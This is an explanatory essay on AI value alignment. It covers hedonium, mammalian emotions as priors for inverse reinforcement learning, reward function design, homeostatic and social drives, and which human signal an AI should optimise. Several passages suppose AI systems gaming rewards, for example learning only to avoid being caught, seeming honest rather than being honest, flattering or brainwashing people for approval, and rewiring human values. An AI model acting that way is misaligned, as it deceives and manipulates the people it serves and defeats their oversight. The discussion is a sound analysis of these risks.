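An AI built to maximize pleasure might not preserve humans. Some writers use the word *hedonium* for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an AI filling the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience it can have. A goal of only minimizing suffering would be even more dangerous, since the surest way to end human suffering is to kill everyone painlessly.

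A pluralist can agree that the 1,000 units of pleasure are good and still reject the outcome, because it contains no friendship, knowledge or adventure. A committed hedonist may accept it, because if pleasure is the only good, a world with ten times as much of it is better. On this view, people dislike the idea only because they are used to getting pleasure from friends and concerts.

Both will reject the outcome if the measure is wrong. Suppose the AI's instrument really detects 'wanting', and the stimulation makes people crave more of it without giving them any pleasure. The true total then falls from 100 to 0. A hedonist who wants the most expected pleasure should accept the stimulation only if the chance p that the instrument is right satisfies:

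1,000p > 100

This requires only a 10% chance, a risk a hedonist might be tempted to take. If a mistake would instead produce 10 units of misery for each unit of resources, the condition becomes 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) > 100, and p has to be above 55%. The hedonist would do better to test the instrument on a few volunteers first, which an AI that has already converted the galaxy can't do. Even someone who would welcome hedonium therefore has good reason not to let an AI produce it before anyone knows how to measure pleasure.

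### Mammalian emotions as a starting guess

Engineers could have an AI learn what people value by watching them, instead of defining happiness in advance. One method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the rewards that would explain a person's behaviour. Many rewards could explain the same behaviour, so the AI needs some initial assumptions. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests taking these assumptions from Panksepp's seven emotional systems.

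Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They think people's basic values may conflict less than their demands do. For example, two friends might disagree about a restaurant because one wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant would suit them both. Sarma and Hay hope an AI could resolve conflicts between cultures in a similar way, by looking for the mammalian values that people share.

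A good starting guess would let the AI learn faster. Suppose a household robot sees its owner share her dinner with her dog. She may love the dog, or she may be getting rid of leftovers. The robot can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman is twice as likely to share a meal with a dog if she loves it. A robot that starts with even odds that she loves the dog reaches odds of 16 to 1 after four shared meals, while a robot that starts with odds of 1 to 8 needs seven. In the meantime it may do something terrible, like the robot Sarma and Hay imagine, which cooks the family pet because it has recognised that the animal is nutritious but not that the family loves it.

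Under Bayes' rule, a starting guess can also do harm. If the robot gives a value a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will teach it that people hold that value. Sarma and Hay don't treat Panksepp's list, which omits honesty and fair trials, as a complete list of what people can care about. They say that mammalian values are not the same as human values, and they expect the AI to learn the rest from human culture.

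Constructionists would reject the guess itself, since they deny that people inherit separate systems for fear and rage. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledge the dispute, including Barrett's suggestion that much of the older research depends on questionable interpretations. They propose finding the "linchpin" results that whole bodies of research depend on, and repeating those experiments before anyone uses the results to design an AI. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, report opening an online project to collect suggestions.

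The maps of hedonic hotspots would be a good candidate for replication, because they come almost entirely from one laboratory and its collaborators. Repeating Panksepp's experiments would do less to settle the argument about emotions, which is largely about how to interpret those experiments. Sarma and colleagues recognise that some controversies need expert debate more than replication.

A wrong guess does limited harm if the AI treats it as tentative and the evidence corrects it. But behavioural evidence doesn't correct every mistake. An AI that watched rats return repeatedly to an electrified rod would infer that they valued the shocks, and watching longer would only make it more confident. To avoid this mistake, it would need to know that an animal can 'want' something without 'liking' it, which is a different kind of knowledge from a list of emotions.

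It also matters whether the AI is supposed to understand these emotions or have them. A doctor can recognise rage in a patient without feeling it. An AI should certainly know about rage too, but hardly anybody would want it to be enraged. Much of what Sarma and Hay propose is about understanding emotions, but they also describe an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which suggests that it would have mammalian drives of its own.

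### Giving an AI human drives

Byrnes wants to put some human drives, but not the nastier ones, into an AI's reward function, the part of the code that scores what happens. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that this tiny piece of code has enormous effects. For example, reversing the signs of AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing would make it superhuman at losing.

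Designers can easily reward the wrong thing. If they penalise an AI for misbehaving, they are really penalising it for getting caught, since the penalty comes only when somebody notices. Yet Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has only a few paragraphs on what the rewards should be. Neuroscientists also tend to study how the brain learns from rewards and neglect what it finds rewarding.

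Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review what is known about the brain's rewards. The brain generates these rewards internally, even when an experimenter supplies the juice that an animal finds rewarding. It has many, including rewards for food, water, sleep, sex and affection, and they change over a lifetime. Many are *homeostatic*, meaning they shrink as the animal meets its need. For example, a thirsty person enjoys water but may find it unpleasant after drinking two litres.

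Homeostatic rewards might stop an AI from going to extremes. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Mineault and colleagues suggest that an AI with homeostatic drives would find each further paperclip less rewarding. In the example with 100 units to spend, suppose that the reward from stimulation starts at 10 per unit and falls by 0.3 with each unit the AI spends. It will stop when another unit of stimulation is worth no more than a unit of ordinary goods:

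10 − 0.3x = 1, so x = 30

It then spends the other 70 units on ordinary goods. Changing only the shape of the reward produces this much less extreme result.

But an AI with modest needs can still take drastic steps to secure them. One that wanted exactly ten paperclips might turn a city into a fortress so that nobody could ever take one. Human rewards also aren't all homeostatic in the same way. Mineault and colleagues note that the reward from food never falls to nothing, perhaps because the body can store fat but not much water. They also mention speculation that the brain handles money more like food than like water.

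A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that any reward function can be safe on its own, because a very capable AI that optimises any single number hard enough will tend towards extreme solutions. The commenter thinks designers also need other tools, such as constraints and ways to inspect what the AI is doing. Byrnes agrees that the problem is unsolved but hopes that a better understanding of human social drives will help.

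Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, concentrates on two social drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* makes it pleasant when a friend feels good about *you*. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

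An AI with only Sympathy Reward would be another pleasure maximiser. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replacing them with hedonium. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. Ordinary people feel sympathy too, but they don't force strangers into experience machines. In people, Approval Reward leads to pride, a wish to follow social norms and respect for what others want.

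Byrnes argues that there must be some strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding everything else, because the AI maximises pleasure if it is overwhelmingly strong, and it has no effect if it is vanishingly weak. That doesn't follow, as Byrnes partly admits, because the AI might go straight from too little concern for people's happiness to too much as designers increased the strength. Even if there is a safe range, nobody knows where it is.

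### Same drive, different values

Copying a drive into an AI need not copy the values that people learn from it. A young songbird, for example, memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises, according to Mineault and colleagues. Its dopamine neurons fire more when its own song comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Two birds with the same drive but different tutors will therefore aim at different songs. Similarly, a machine with a perfect copy of this drive would aim to sound like traffic if an engineer played it recordings of traffic.

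Something similar could happen with Approval Reward. A child who wants approval often has to earn it, partly because adults notice when she cheats. An AI might find that flattery works better, and a much more powerful one could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes thinks an AI would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because seeming honest affects people's immediate reactions.

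Byrnes hopes that pride will hold up better than the fear of getting caught. People sometimes try to behave in a way that a fictional character would admire, and that character can't be brainwashed into approving. Pride can also grow out of a drive that isn't social. Someone who loves the taste of wine may come to admire wine experts, and then take pride in being one. Similarly, an AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them honestly. Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AI like this, which would work out the risks from future AI and tell people the truth about them. Byrnes expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

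The plan depends on the AI's circumstances as well as its drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes explains that we could predict an AI's behaviour from our own if it were like a human in every respect. But it won't grow up in a human body in a human community, and researchers probably won't copy the brain's circuits completely. Designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine, and nobody has written one.

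A loving upbringing can't replace the right drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of those people have lost limbs when the animals attacked them. A good upbringing also may not last. Children who behave well at home may pick up quite different habits when they move to a distant city, and an AI that keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory could change in the same way.

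Researchers would also have to identify the human drives, and brain recordings may not be enough to do that. Mineault and colleagues describe a study of English speakers listening to podcasts. A computer model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so a model can predict brain activity well without having learned the task the brain is performing.

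### A goal as varied as people's judgements

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) draw on Barrett's constructionist work to propose instead that society write an explicit goal for AI. They argue that this goal must have as much variety as the moral judgements it has to respect.

Their argument starts from the *law of requisite variety* in cybernetics, the study of control systems. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a doctor sees patients with twelve diseases, each needing a different treatment. If the doctor has only three treatments, at least nine of the diseases will go uncured, however cleverly the doctor uses them.

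Aliman and Kester think that classical utilitarianism has too little variety, because it judges only outcomes. Two hikers with identical broken legs have suffered the same outcome, even if one slipped and a thief pushed the other. Most people judge the two events very differently. According to *dyadic morality*, a psychological theory that Aliman and Kester adopt, an act seems more immoral the more it looks like an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. They therefore replace U(s′), the value of an outcome s′, with:

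U_x(s, a, s′)

This is the value that person x places on getting from situation s to situation s′ by action a. In line with constructionism, it also depends on the person's bodily feelings, surroundings and past experience. These change, so society would have to update the goal regularly, just as it holds regular elections.

To combine everyone's values, each person would divide one vote among factors that scientists can measure. Suppose a hospital AI has to choose between a strong sedative, which scores 9 for pain relief and 2 for keeping the patient alert, and a mild one, which scores 5 and 8. Ana gives pain relief a weight of 0.7 and alertness 0.3. Ben gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives:

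| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sedative | 6.9 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Mild sedative | 5.9 | 7.4 | 13.3 |

The AI chooses the mild sedative. Ana and Ben don't have to agree about the weights, only about which factors may count, how to add them up and how to check the results. But they do have to accept that relief and alertness belong on one scale, which Walasek and Brown would dispute.

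A more basic difficulty is that Ashby's law concerns a controller's responses, not its goal. AlphaZero has a simple goal but responds to a huge number of chess positions, so the law doesn't show that an ethical goal has to be complicated. Aliman and Kester can reply that the rules of chess define winning completely, whereas an AI that must not violate people's ethical intuitions needs a model of those intuitions. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on psychology instead of cybernetics. A hedonist could accept the psychology and still say that an AI should do what is good, whether or not it matches people's intuitions.

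Their method of checking the goal brings back some of the trouble with pleasure. Before anyone used the AI, people would watch films or virtual-reality simulations of what it might do, while researchers measured how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. If I_n(t) is the valence that person n feels at time t, the score is the total over everyone and over the whole simulation:

score = Σₙ ∫ I_n(t) dt

A cheerful film about a contented dictatorship might outscore an honest film about a painful but necessary reform. Aliman and Kester would also track people's satisfaction or well-being once the AI was in use, which should catch some of these mistakes.

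Aliman and Kester also suggest that people with high well-being would judge moral questions more alike, which would make their judgements easier for an AI to match. This may be harmless if people agree more because they live well. But an AI that scores better when people are easier to model also has a reason to simplify them, which is similar to the fault Hibbard found in his own design. Aliman and Kester left experiments for future work, so their paper doesn't show how often this would happen.

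### Which signal should the AI follow?

Anyone who wanted to take an AI's target from the brain or from behaviour would have to choose between 'liking', 'wanting', reported feeling and choice. The four often agree, but they don't have to. Suppose a man has a free evening and the scores for his options, out of 10, are:

| Evening | 'Liking' reaction | 'Wanting' | Enjoyment he would report |
|---|---|---|---|
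| Chocolate pudding | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Slot machines | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| A concert | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Visiting his father in hospital | 2 | 3 | 3 |

He chooses to visit his father in hospital. Only an AI that followed his choice would drive him there. One that maximised 'liking' would give him pudding, one that maximised 'wanting' would take him to the slot machines, and one that maximised reported enjoyment would buy him a concert ticket.

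I made up the numbers, but the experiments on rats and music listeners and the survey of students found gaps like these.

Combining the signals doesn't solve the problem. If the AI allowed only evenings that scored at least 5 in every column, the man would get pudding every night and never see his father.

The brain evidence gives a good reason not to use 'wanting' as a measure of pleasure, but it doesn't show which of the other signals an AI should follow. A hedonist would want to maximise the pleasure that people consciously feel, which neither 'liking' reactions nor self-reports measure reliably. Someone who thinks people should run their own lives would want the AI to follow people's choices, though these aren't always consistent.

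Muehlhauser and Helm suggest looking in the brain for better evidence of a person's values. They distinguish a system that repeats whatever brought reward before from one that works out the consequences of each action. The man may be drawn to the slot machines by habit even though he would choose the hospital after deliberating. If the deliberative system is more consistent than behaviour as a whole, researchers might be able to read a person's real values from it. Brain recordings could show that such a system exists and how consistent it is, but not that it deserves more authority than the others. People who deliberate sometimes talk themselves out of things they would have been right to do.

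Any of these signals would also give a powerful AI a reason to change the person who produces it. The AI could stimulate the man's hotspots, make him crave something easy to supply, train him to report 10 out of 10, or persuade him to choose whatever was easiest to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm add that rewiring people could make their desires easier to satisfy by stopping those desires from conflicting. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

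The AI could instead judge each plan by what people valued before the plan changed them. It would have no reason to make the man love slot machines, since he doesn't now want to become someone who does. But people's values also change for good reasons, and Byrnes describes a similar dilemma about an AI's own values. Nobody can predict what an AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding unless its designers lock in some of its values, but doing so rules out moral progress. An AI that had locked in the values of ancient Greece would presumably still defend slavery.
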